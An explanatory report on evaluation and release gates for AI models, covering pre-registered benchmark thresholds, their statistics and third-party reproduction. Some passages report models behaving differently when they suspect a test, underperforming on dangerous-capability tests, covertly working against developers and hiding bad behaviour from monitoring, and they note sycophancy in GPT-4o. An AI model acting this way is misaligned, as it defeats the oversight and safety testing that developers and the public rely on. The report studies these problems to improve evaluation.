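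Whether models behave better or worse when they suspect a test matters a great deal for a release gate, and the evidence is mixed. The common worry is that they behave better. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite at OpenAI. They tested whether six models respected warnings when working as agents, and compared the results with the same models' behaviour in similar real coding sessions. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

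A model's belief about the purpose of the test seemed to matter more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate fell to 22.8% when they thought the aim was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment in which they told models about the test. Saying only that it was an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the right purpose raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it substantially. They tested only six models and matched test cases to real sessions only approximately.

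*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. On a set of adversarial prompts, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of ability than when it treated the prompt as a test of safety.

These results weaken safety thresholds more than ability thresholds. If a model detects signs that it is being tested on programming, it may perform better than it does for customers, but it cannot show a skill it lacks. It can easily refuse harmful requests in a test, though, and accept them later. It can also hold back in a test of dangerous abilities, where a low score is already weak evidence that the model lacks them.

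Because the error can run either way, a stricter threshold may not compensate for it. Comparisons between models are more reliable. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* notes that the models that scored better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A test like this can therefore support "no worse than our previous model" better than it can support "ignores fewer than 2% of warnings".

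To see how much a safety score depends on the model's awareness of being tested, a developer can score the runs in which its reasoning mentions a test separately from the others. At the rate the institute found, a 400-run test would leave only 16 runs for comparison, which may be too few. The developer can also repeat Hsu and Arnesen's experiment by stating different purposes for the same test. If the score varies widely, it is too unstable to use for a threshold.

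Another option is to make the test more realistic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes replaying real conversations, with identifying details removed, and having the new model continue them. Testing agents this way requires simulated tool responses, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in them can still reveal to the model that it is being tested. A developer with no earlier product has no conversations to replay, but the invented developer could ask its fifteen partner companies for permission to use theirs. Those conversations would show how the model treats ordinary warnings and restrictions, but they would contain few serious attempts at misuse. To assess misuse, the developer would have to rely more on the outside team that tries to retrain the model into writing attack code.

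## Fixing the benchmark threshold before the test

Once the developer of the invented coding model trusts its benchmark, it has to decide what score counts as a pass, and it should be able to prove later that it did so before running the test. Readers of published evaluations can rarely check this. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a programme for testing AI products, asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. The maker of PRML, a tool for recording thresholds in advance, read all 29 case studies from the 2025 and 2026 rounds and could work out the pass rule in only three, according to Manifund's *PRML*, a page on a crowdfunding site. The maker is asking for money to close this gap and so has an interest in finding a large one, but has published the count document by document.

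Medicine dealt with the same problem through pre-registration, and *Preregistering NLP Research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) explored how NLP researchers could adopt it. Few developers have followed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a common format for evaluation reports, has a field for pre-registration, but PRML's maker writes that the project found it filled in for 0.0% of 635 benchmarks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, compares fixing criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration, according to PRML's maker. NIST asked for comments on the draft by 31 March 2026.

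### What the registration has to fix

If a developer leaves a choice open before the test, it can make that choice in its own favour afterwards. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) simulated an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and analysis rules, the results ranged from strong anchoring to a strong effect in the opposite direction. A coding benchmark allows less freedom because its tasks and scoring are already fixed, but the developer still has ten things to write down before the test.

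| What to fix | Entry for the invented coding model |
|---|---|
| Artifact version and file hash | Version 1.0 of the weights, with a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does |
| Benchmark version | Version 2 of the 400 tasks, with a hash of the task files |
| Harness | Release 1.3, with the exact prompts, one attempt per task, a 30-minute limit and no internet access |
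| Metric | Number of tasks on which the model's code passes every hidden test |
| Comparison model | The developer's previous model, run on the same tasks in the same harness |
| Threshold | At least 334 tasks solved |
| Margin | At least 12 more tasks solved than the previous model, and a lead too large to put down to chance |
| Sample size | All 400 tasks, one run |
| Failed runs | A crash or time-out counts as an unsolved task |
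| Amendments | Dated, with a reason, and filed before the run they affect |

The rule for failed runs can decide whether a model passes. Suppose the model solves 326 tasks and crashes on ten others. If crashes count as failures, it falls short of the 334 it needs. If the developer excludes those ten tasks, the model has solved 326 of 390, which exactly meets the equivalent threshold. Both rules are defensible, but a developer who chooses between them after the run knows which one lets the model pass.

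The developer can't compute the file hash until training ends, but should settle the threshold well before then. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) provides a two-part form. Researchers describe the problem, data and metrics before training, then describe the finished model before testing it. The second part has a space for changes to the first and a question about whether the researchers have already accessed the test data. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) fixed its decision rule before the first compressed model existed, so the rule could not have been fitted to that model's results.

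Vaccaro's template also covers development history, such as how many prompts and models the team tried beforehand. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but the one the team registers may have scored best by chance.

### How high to set the threshold

The gate has so far required a model to solve 320 of the 400 tasks, exactly the claimed 80%. That threshold is too easy to pass by luck, because a model's score on 400 tasks will usually be a little above or below its true rate, which is the share it would solve of an endless supply of similar tasks.

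If the true rate is 78%, the model will solve 312 of the 400 tasks on average. The standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies, is the square root of 400 × 0.78 × 0.22, or about 8.3 tasks. The threshold of 320 is just under one standard deviation above the average, so the normal curve gives the model about a 17% chance of reaching it. This is an approximation because the curve is continuous, while the number of solved tasks is always whole. The exact binomial probability is 18.3%, which is the sum of C(400, k) × 0.78^k × 0.22^(400−k) for every k from 320 to 400, where C(400, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of 400.

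The chance that all ten such versions fail is 0.817^10, or 13%, which gives the earlier figure of 87% for the best of ten. This assumes independent results. Real versions of a model tend to solve the same tasks, so 87% is an upper limit. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculated that 27 related variants can need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are.

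To support the claim that the model solves at least 80% of tasks, the developer should require a score that a model at exactly 80% would reach at most 5% of the time, the usual convention. On 400 tasks, such a model solves 320 on average, with a standard deviation of 8. The normal approximation puts the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the average, at 333.2, which the developer rounds up to 334, or 83.5%. By exact calculation, a model at 80% solves at least 334 tasks 4.3% of the time and at least 333 tasks 5.7% of the time.

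| True rate | Chance of solving at least 320 | Chance of solving at least 334 |
|---|---|---|
| 78% | 18% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 53% | 4.3% |
| 82% | 87% | 24% |
| 85% | over 99% | 82% |

The bottom right figure would be 83% if the developer used the normal curve and forgot to round 333.2 up. The stricter threshold also greatly reduces the problem of testing many versions, since the best of ten independent versions at 78% would pass only about 4% of the time.

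However, a model with a true rate of 82% fails the stricter test three times out of four, even though the developer's claim is true. Using more tasks makes such a model more likely to pass. For a true rate p above 80%, an 80% chance of passing requires n ≈ [(1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) ÷ (p − 0.8)]² tasks, which is 368 for a model at 85% and about 2,400 for one at 82%. Running each task several times can also help. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an example in which more answers per question cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%.

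If the developer can't run 2,400 tasks, it can keep the threshold at 320 and make a weaker claim, such as "solved 80% of this benchmark, with a margin of error of about four points". The developer of the invented model chooses 334 because it can't recall the weights.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent. If many come from the same few software projects, a model that understands one project will solve several related tasks, and its score will vary more. If that doubled the variance, the threshold would rise to 339. A second attempt on the same 400 tasks after more training also raises the chance of a lucky pass. A developer that wants to allow two attempts can register both and split the 5% between them, which makes the threshold 336 each time.

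### Comparisons, and rates that must stay low

Many gates require a model to beat another model rather than reach a fixed score. When the two models are tested on separate sets, a two-point gap is often within the noise, even with a few thousand items (*evalci*, 2026). Yang and Chen found that 391 of 394 claims that one model outranked the next on a public leaderboard lacked statistical support, even before they allowed for hidden variants.

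Comparing two models task by task helps because tasks that both solve or both fail drop out of the comparison. Suppose the invented model solves 40 tasks that its predecessor fails, and fails 22 that its predecessor solves. If the two were equally good, each of the 62 disagreements would be a coin toss, and the new model would win 40 or more only about 1.5% of the time. Its lead of 18 tasks also exceeds the registered margin of 12.

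Requiring a model to beat the best published score is also a problem because the top score on a long list usually reflects luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that the score of the two models tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified was 0.9 points too high. Seven of the 13 rises in the top score during 2025 were smaller than that. The overstatement falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many tasks.

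For a harmful behaviour, the threshold is a rate the model must stay under. If a model gives no harmful answers to 400 prompts, the developer can be 95% confident that its true rate on similar prompts is below about 0.75%. A gate that requires 95% confidence that the rate is under 1% therefore allows no harmful answers in 400 prompts, and a model with a true rate of 0.1% would fail it a third of the time. Showing that a new model is safer than an old one takes many more prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,679 prompts per model.

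### Proving when the threshold was set

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not when it was written. *Large Language Models for Forecasting of Electricity Price Spikes* (2026) acknowledges this limit. The researchers froze their plan on 13 October 2026, replaced it on 18 October after 44 dated amendments, and opened the test data once, on 20 October. They published the hashes, but the claim that nobody had looked at the test data earlier rests on their own records. For *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), the researchers recorded the time of the freeze to the second, but in a repository that outsiders can't see.

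A developer can get stronger evidence by filing the plan with a third party. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) hashed its 900 questions before querying any model, then registered the study on the Open Science Framework, a public site that records the date. A company that wants to keep its benchmark secret can file only the hash and reveal the plan later. PRML does this with nine fields, including the threshold, metric and dataset, and an independent authority timestamps the hash.

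Hashes alone would let a developer file ten plans with different thresholds and reveal only the plan whose threshold its model met. The registry should therefore show how many plans each developer has filed for an artifact. PRML also can't yet link a plan to the run that tested it, which its maker calls the main remaining gap. One assurance firm told the maker that its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. For a gate with an outside assessor, a signed and dated plan in the assessor's files may well be enough.

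### Thresholds chosen late and thresholds moved

A common failure is choosing the threshold after looking at the data. If the invented model solves 326 tasks and the developer then announces a threshold of 325, the report will look the same as one whose threshold was set before the test. If the developer registers the threshold, a reader can compare the filing date with the date of the first run.

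Some researchers have reported setting thresholds or registering analyses after the results were in. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reruns a model's published tests and counts a score as confirmed if it falls within 0.02 of the original. The author set that figure after running the experiment and labelled it as such. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), in which an AI agent designed and ran the studies under a researcher's direction, includes a more serious case. One analysis was registered a day after its result, in a document that said the registration came first. The project has withdrawn the document.

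You can't tell from the dates whether a developer ran the test privately before registering. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) gives the imagined example of Hippocrates, who examines ten soldiers with brain injuries, sees which of his two theories fits, and registers only that one. The best protection is for someone else to hold the test tasks until the developer has registered its plan.

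The other failure is moving the threshold after a disappointing result. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) warns that adjusting a gate's thresholds after seeing outcomes introduces selection bias, because the adjusted gate will favour those outcomes. Developers have also revised the safety thresholds in their frameworks, sometimes for good reasons. Registration doesn't prevent such changes, but it keeps the old threshold on record next to the new one.

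PRML's maker also had to change a condition after publishing it. The project's funding page first said that PRML would go into maintenance mode unless another software framework adopted it by 1 December 2026. On 29 August the maker corrected the page, moving the deadline to 1 February 2027 and also accepting a paid contract or an organisation that requires PRML records. The new condition is easier to meet, but the maker described the old one instead of deleting it, so readers can see the change.

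Some teams have kept to their rules when the results were unfavorable. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers ruled out lowering any threshold and wrote in advance what they would claim after each possible outcome. All three first-stage gates failed, and they reported every failure. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) describes a system in which a small model drafts plans and a separate checker decides which to release. The main experiment produced no wrongly released plans, but a follow-up produced one in 146. This triggered a stopping rule the team had registered, and they paused the follow-up.

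A registration can also expose a breach that doesn't change the threshold. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) registered a plan not to look at any results until all sixty training runs had finished. The software scored each run as it completed, so the researchers saw the outcomes early and then corrected an error in a denominator. The paper reports that no scientific rule changed because of what they saw, but concedes that they lost the protection they had planned.

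### Li's registered release

Li registered a dated plan on 1 October 2026 and carried out nearly the whole procedure in public. Li's model reads an article about a clinical trial and judges whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Li trained one version on all 2,657 training articles and keeps it private because many of the articles have restrictive licences. The version for release was trained only on the 1,431 articles with permissive licences.

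The original registration, filed at 00:36 UTC, applied to the private version, which then met all four criteria on the test set. At 15:31 UTC the same day, before the version for release had made any test predictions, Li filed an amendment that applied the same criteria to it. At 13:40 UTC on 2 October, Li froze the release candidate, its settings and the hash of each file before starting the test. The model went public later that day.

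The test had 1,218 questions drawn from 333 articles. Li compared the model with Gemma 4 31B-it, a Google model almost eight times as large, which read the same text but had no training for the task. The criteria use three measures. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Log loss is a penalty that grows as the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Macro-F1 measures accuracy, giving each of the three possible answers equal weight.

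| Criterion | Condition | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | At most 0.05 | 0.0168 |
| Log loss against a baseline that gives every question the same probabilities | Lower, with the whole 95% interval on the right side of zero | Lower by 0.8603 (0.8104 to 0.9078) |
| Log loss against Gemma | Lower, with the whole 95% interval on the right side of zero | Lower by 0.1829 (0.1164 to 0.2598) |
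| Macro-F1 against Gemma | Not lower | 0.9248 against 0.8668 |

Li calculated the intervals by resampling whole articles, because questions about the same article are related. The model had to meet all four criteria, so Li didn't need to correct for multiple comparisons. In the power analysis, which covered the log-loss comparison with Gemma, the released model had an 80% chance of passing if its true advantage was 0.0718. The measured advantage was about two and a half times that.

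Some criteria were easier to meet than others. The model's calibration error was 0.0373 before Li adjusted its probabilities, which already met the limit of 0.05. Any competent model should beat a baseline that ignores the question. The macro-F1 comparison had no margin for chance, so a tiny lead due to luck would have been enough. The log-loss comparison was therefore the only hard test, though Gemma answered with its reasoning mode off and without any examples.

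Li acknowledges that this was the second use of the test set. Three decisions about the released model, including not to use a larger base model, drew on the private version's test results, and Li disclosed all three in the amendment. The test answers have been public since 2019, so either model may have been trained on them, and nobody can prove that the test was blind. No outside party ran the test. Li was the sole author, with Claude writing much of the code, and may later build a company on the model.

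The registration was still useful because Li had also fixed in advance how to interpret some additional checks, and the released model did badly on one of them. If the treatment and the comparison in a question are swapped, a model that follows the comparison should change "increased" to "decreased" and vice versa. The released model did so for only 67% of such answers, which Li calls a weakness. This didn't affect the release because the swap test wasn't one of the four criteria. Li also lists every departure from the plan and its effect, including a planned comparison that never ran because of a faulty version check.

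### The case against strict registration

Opponents of registration argue that it is slow and discourages people from following up surprises. In Søgaard and colleagues' dialogue between two invented philosophers, the sceptic says that much good research on language models starts without a hypothesis, and that quick publication lets others find errors sooner. Researchers who have publicly predicted a result may also become more determined to find it.

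Defenders of registration reply that it only has to separate confirmatory work, which tests a claim made in advance, from exploratory work, which looks for new ones. A researcher who finds something unexpected can still publish it, labelled as exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues recommend registration only where a false result would do serious harm. Publishing model weights is such a case, at least when the claim concerns safety or customers will rely on it, because the weights can't be recalled.

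Their objection about speed mostly concerns registrations that reviewers must approve before the work starts. A release gate needs only a dated record. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, includes such a record in its six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators file the plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase. They may adjust it after a pilot if they document the changes, and they explain every deviation in a final report. Li's two filings and the release all fell within two days, although much of the planning came earlier.

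Unexpected findings are harder to handle. In Hofman and colleagues' trial of the two-part form, one student registered a plan to fill gaps in the data with the average value and kept to it even after deciding that the most common value would work better. A gate that worked the same way could pass an artifact with a serious fault because nobody had thought to register a test for it. OpenAI's expert testers had only a vague feeling that the sycophantic version of GPT-4o was off, and no registered criterion would have captured that feeling.

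The developer can avoid this by letting unregistered findings delay or stop a release, but not help an artifact pass. If the invented model scores 340 and an engineer then notices that it deletes users' files, the developer holds it back. If it scores 326 but does unexpectedly well on database tasks, the model still fails, though the developer can report the database result as exploratory. To claim that result, the developer has to register it and test the model on new tasks.

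Benchmark faults found after the run need a similar rule. The developer can rescore the model without the broken tasks if it removes all of them, whether the model passed or failed them, and publishes both scores. The score under the registered plan still decides whether the model passes the gate, unless the developer amends the plan and runs the model on new tasks.

None of this works if the people involved don't understand why the test set can be used only once. The trial by Hofman and colleagues had only six participants, all doctoral students doing machine-learning research. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, half described steps that would have reused the test data, even though they had just filled in the form. A developer should therefore give control of the 400 tasks to someone outside the team that trains the model.

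## Getting the result reproduced by a third party

Suppose the invented coding model solved 336 of the 400 tasks (84%) in its registered run, two more than its threshold. The gate also requires an outside team to reproduce the result before the developer releases the weights. Before that team starts, the developer should add to the registered plan who the team will be, how much of the work it will redo, what it will receive, how close its score has to come and who may publish the outcome.

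### How much of the work to redo

Outsiders can check a benchmark result at four levels of effort.

| Level | What the outsiders do | What this can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-scoring | Run the hidden tests again on the model's saved answers | Scoring bugs and wrong totals | Answers that came from another model |
| Rerunning | Run the released weights through the developer's harness on the same 400 tasks | A score from another version, a very lucky run, unrecorded settings | Faulty tests and leaked tasks |
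| Rebuilding | Write their own harness and tasks | Bugs in the developer's harness, a score that depends on leaked tasks | The cause of a low score, which may only mean harder tasks |
| Retraining | Train a new model with the developer's data and method | A training method that doesn't work as described | Faults in the released file, because the new model is a different file |

Re-scoring needs no expensive hardware, so there is little reason to skip it. The invented developer needs at least a rerun, because its claim is about one particular file. Rebuilding is also worth the expense when the weights can't be recalled, because it protects best against leaked tasks. Retraining matters if the developer makes claims about its method, but a gate for a single model can usually omit it.

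The badges of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) are a good model for keeping these levels apart. One badge means that the authors have put their materials in a permanent public archive. They can earn it without anyone having run their code, and under ACM's older rules the archive doesn't even have to be complete. Another badge, with the grades Functional and Reusable, means that reviewers have examined the materials and found that they run. Only the badges for reproduced and replicated results mean that someone else got the result. A developer that uploads its weights and harness has only reached the equivalent of the archive badge.

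ACM's older rules also required a peer-reviewed publication as evidence for a results badge, which is too slow for a product launch. Sysartifacts' guide *Available Badges* describes a faster procedure used by computer systems conferences. Members of a review committee run the authors' materials on the same set-up or a comparable one, and award the badge if their results support the paper's main claims within an allowed tolerance. A release gate can copy this procedure almost unchanged.

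### What the outside team receives

For the invented model, the package contains:

- the weights, with the hash that the developer registered;
- release 1.3 of the harness, together with the operating system and software libraries it ran on;
- the task files and hidden tests, which the team must delete afterwards;
- the registered plan, including the prompts, the limits on time and attempts, and the rule for crashes;
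- the model's saved answers and the result for each task, in a sealed file that the team opens after its own run.

The results for each task matter because totals can agree by accident. Two runs may both score 336 yet disagree on 60 tasks, which would suggest that something other than the model changed. Sealing the file stops the outsiders from adjusting their set-up until they reach the expected number.

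Someone who didn't build the harness should first install the package on a clean machine. The package should answer any question that person has to ask the developer. Reproducing results from a model that searches the web takes extra preparation because pages change between runs. Vishwarupe and colleagues mention that Anthropic used a fixed index of about 100,000 web documents to make one evaluation reproducible.

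The outsiders should leave the prompts unchanged when checking a published score, even if they think they could improve them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU, recommends scoring every answer by the same criteria but lets the prompts and settings vary with the purpose of the test. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do should adapt the prompts to it. If the outsiders do this and the model solves 350 tasks, they have learned something about its ability but haven't reproduced the published score of 336.

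### How close the two scores have to be

ACM's older rules require a reproduced result to agree with the original within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment. The match need not be exact, but the difference must not change the main claims. For a benchmark, the developer can calculate how much two scores would differ by chance, which depends heavily on whether the third party uses the same tasks.

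If the outsiders write 400 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, and the model's true rate is 83%, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.83 × 0.17 ÷ 400), or 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or about 2.7 points. In 95% of cases, the two scores will be within 1.96 of these larger standard deviations of each other, or about 5.2 points.

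An outside score of 79% doesn't contradict the developer's 84%. If the model's true rate were 83% on both sets, a gap of at least five points would appear 6–7% of the time. But the lower score weakens the claim that the model solves at least 80% of such tasks. The model solved 652 of the 800 tasks in the two sets, or 81.5%, and a model with a true rate of exactly 80% would do at least that well about 15% of the time. That exceeds the 5% standard the developer used for its threshold, so the combined results are not enough to establish the claim.

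Some drop from the published score is normal even when nobody has made a mistake, because developers publish the scores that pass, and those include the lucky ones. On a 400-task benchmark, a model with a true success rate of 82% passes a threshold of 334 solved tasks about a quarter of the time. When it passes, it solves 338 tasks on average, but on new tasks it will average 328.

Much of the luck in a benchmark score comes from which tasks are in it, so if the outsiders rerun the same 400 tasks, that luck affects both scores equally. Only the tasks that the model sometimes solves and sometimes fails can change the total. If the model always solves 300 of the tasks, never solves 40, and has a 60% chance of solving each of the other 60, it will average 336 solved tasks. The variance of one run is 60 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 14.4, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √28.8,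 or 5.4 tasks. The 95% allowance is about 10 tasks, or 2.6 points, which is half the allowance for separate tasks.

Results of 316 and 336 on the same tasks contradict each other. With these figures, chance would produce such a gap less than once in a thousand pairs of runs, so the third party should look for a difference in the set-up.

A developer won't know the true probabilities for each task, but it can estimate the allowance by running an earlier model twice in the same harness, counting the tasks whose result changed, and doubling the square root of that count. If 29 tasks changed, the allowance is about 11. The invented gate allows a difference of 10 tasks in either direction, since a score of 350 would be as puzzling as one of 322.

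If the scores differ by more, the outsiders can find the cause in stages. They first re-score the developer's saved answers. If they get 336, the scoring is the same and the difference arose while the model was writing its answers. They then compare the settings, the file hashes, and the tasks where the results diverged, in that order.

### Why the same weights give different answers

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two runs can differ even on one machine. Turning the randomness off doesn't remove every difference. Computers round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests a server is handling together. When two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change the choice,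 and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

Companies that serve a model can introduce larger differences. Some store the weights at lower precision to save memory. Their software may convert a conversation into the model's input format incorrectly, or cut off long answers. Slower machines could also lower the score of identical weights, because the invented plan gives the model 30 minutes per task and counts a time-out as a failure. Outsiders should report time-outs separately.

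Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, met this problem after publishing the weights of its Kimi K2 model. Other companies served the model to customers, and Moonshot saw large differences between these providers in how well the model made tool calls, which are structured requests to run a program. According to Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, users chose a provider for speed and price and could easily overlook differences in accuracy. The company also complained that the inconsistencies affected K2's benchmark results.

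Moonshot's check sends a fixed set of prompts to a provider and compares the responses with those of its own service. It measures whether the model calls tools in the same cases and whether each call follows the required format. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a post on the blog of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, gives the official figures. In 4,000 requests, Moonshot's standard service made 1,286 tool calls and its Turbo service made 1,301, all without format errors. An engineer then ran the published weights on vLLM and called the first results "broken".

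Moonshot's own two services differed by 15 calls, which gives some idea of how much a provider's results might reasonably vary. The vLLM failure was much larger, and it came from the software around the model. An outside team that tested K2 with that setup could have wrongly concluded that Moonshot had exaggerated.

Moonshot AI later extended the check in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which describes a mathematics test with long answers, to expose damage from lower precision that short tests miss, and early access for providers, so that they can find faults before a model launches. Moonshot also promises a public leaderboard of providers, but it sells access to K2 itself and so will be ranking its own competitors. It reduces this conflict of interest by publishing the tool-call test, which others have already adapted. It has kept its test of longer coding tasks private because that test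 depends on its own infrastructure.

The outsiders should therefore run the invented developer's weights on the software that most downloaders will use, as well as on the developer's own.

### Two scores that outsiders could not match

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that makes the benchmark, tested the released model and published its results on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*). Epoch AI measured a score of about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

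Chance can't explain the 15-point gap between the two o3 results, which would be about four standard deviations if the model and the difficulty had been the same. One possible cause, which Epoch mentioned, is that the tests used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 and 290 problems. Another is that the models differed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested o3 before its release, said that the public version was a different model tuned for chat and products, and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said that the production model was more optimised for real-world use and speed, according to BusinessGhana.

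OpenAI may well have measured 25% correctly, but on a model that was not for sale. A hash check like the one in the hypothetical gate would have caught the mismatch.

In an older case, from September 2024, outside testers had the actual weights. Matt Shumer, who ran the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B as the best open model in the world and reported a score of 99.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, downloaded the weights and found they did no better than an older Meta model on a general knowledge test. Shumer said the upload had gone wrong and offered some testers a private hosted version. That version did better, but not as well as he had claimed, and the testers couldn't see which model it was running. Shumer apologised within days. His project partner, Sahil Chaudhary, later found a bug in the evaluation code that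 had inflated two mathematics scores, including the one on GSM8K.

Rerunning the harness on the final upload would have exposed the faulty weights before the announcement, and re-scoring the saved answers with independent code would probably have exposed the bug. Neither check would have taken long, and access to the private version could not replace them, because a hosted service could be running any model or code.

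### Access to models that stay closed

A company that doesn't publish a model's weights decides what access outside evaluators get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes this access by what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have, and groups these into three levels.

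| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probabilities behind each word | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including retraining | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

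Giving evaluators more access mainly reduces false negatives, where they miss a dangerous ability the model has. Reading the model's reasoning lets them tell a refusal from an inability. With a version that has no safety filters, they can estimate what an attacker might achieve by getting around the filters. Evaluators who have to wait for the public version face its filters, as well as usage limits that may prevent them from collecting enough data.

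Charnock and colleagues also set out the companies' objections. Evaluators could leak trade secrets, work out the model's size from its word probabilities, or misuse a version that never refuses. Supervising them also takes up skilled staff's time. Charnock and colleagues propose remedies from other industries, such as temporary accounts, rooms for reading documents on site and a single liaison person, which seem adequate for most secrets. They suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks because companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. That inference is weak, since companies have mostly volunteered for assessments that gave evaluators little access.

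Time is often the tightest limit. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists the testing periods that companies and evaluators have disclosed. miclchen used Claude to research it and checked samples by hand. The longest recent period was for GPT-5. METR, a non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do on their own, received a first version on 10 July 2025 and sent preliminary results on 1 August. The model launched on 7 August, 20 business days after METR first got access, but the evaluation itself lasted three weeks.

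Other evaluators had much less time. METR had seven days with a version of GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because suitable experiments would have taken too long. These cases may not be typical, since they come only from companies that disclosed how long evaluators had. But no outsider could redo a large safety evaluation in three days, and Apollo's refusal was more informative than a hurried report would have been.

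When evaluators test a closed model through its owner's service, the owner receives their questions and could train on them. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report on this problem, led by Andrew Trask of the non-profit OpenMined. The report's thirty authors know of no outside evaluator who has ever received readable frontier weights to protect a benchmark. They demonstrated, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a method that hides the questions from the model's owner and the weights from the evaluator. Flash-Lite is small and cheap, so the cost of doing the same with the largest models remains uncertain.

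In November 2026 OpenAI named four assessors that will work with its internal models and systems, which goes further than giving access before a launch. It did so partly to meet a promise it had made in an accord with the White House. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can receive unfinished model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

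- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether the safeguards would notice.
- METR will run two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models while they train. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings.

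None of the four has the task of reproducing a published score, so their work complements a reproduction but doesn't replace it. It does address a problem that outsiders can't solve with short tests or prompts alone, which is telling whether a model behaves better or has learned to hide its bad behaviour. In its June 2026 review of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it from the company's monitoring.

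### Who pays, who may publish and who picks the tests

An outside team can have all the access it wants and still not be independent. With FrontierMath, Epoch AI was not independent in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and commissioned its 300 core problems. Epoch also admitted that it hadn't communicated this relationship clearly enough, which had concerned people who contributed problems. According to The Decoder, OpenAI saw many of the problems and solutions before it announced o3. A verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on them, and Epoch kept a separate set private.

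Epoch still published a score less than half of what its funder had announced. Its freedom to publish evidently mattered more than the payment. But that doesn't make the arrangement a good one, because a verbal promise not to train on the problems is very hard to enforce, and an institute with less of a reputation to protect might not have published the score.

The developer has to pay for most reproductions because nobody else will. It can limit this conflict of interest by paying a fixed fee in advance, whatever the outcome. It should also publicly name every team it hired. Otherwise it could hire three teams and mention only the one that came closest to its own result.

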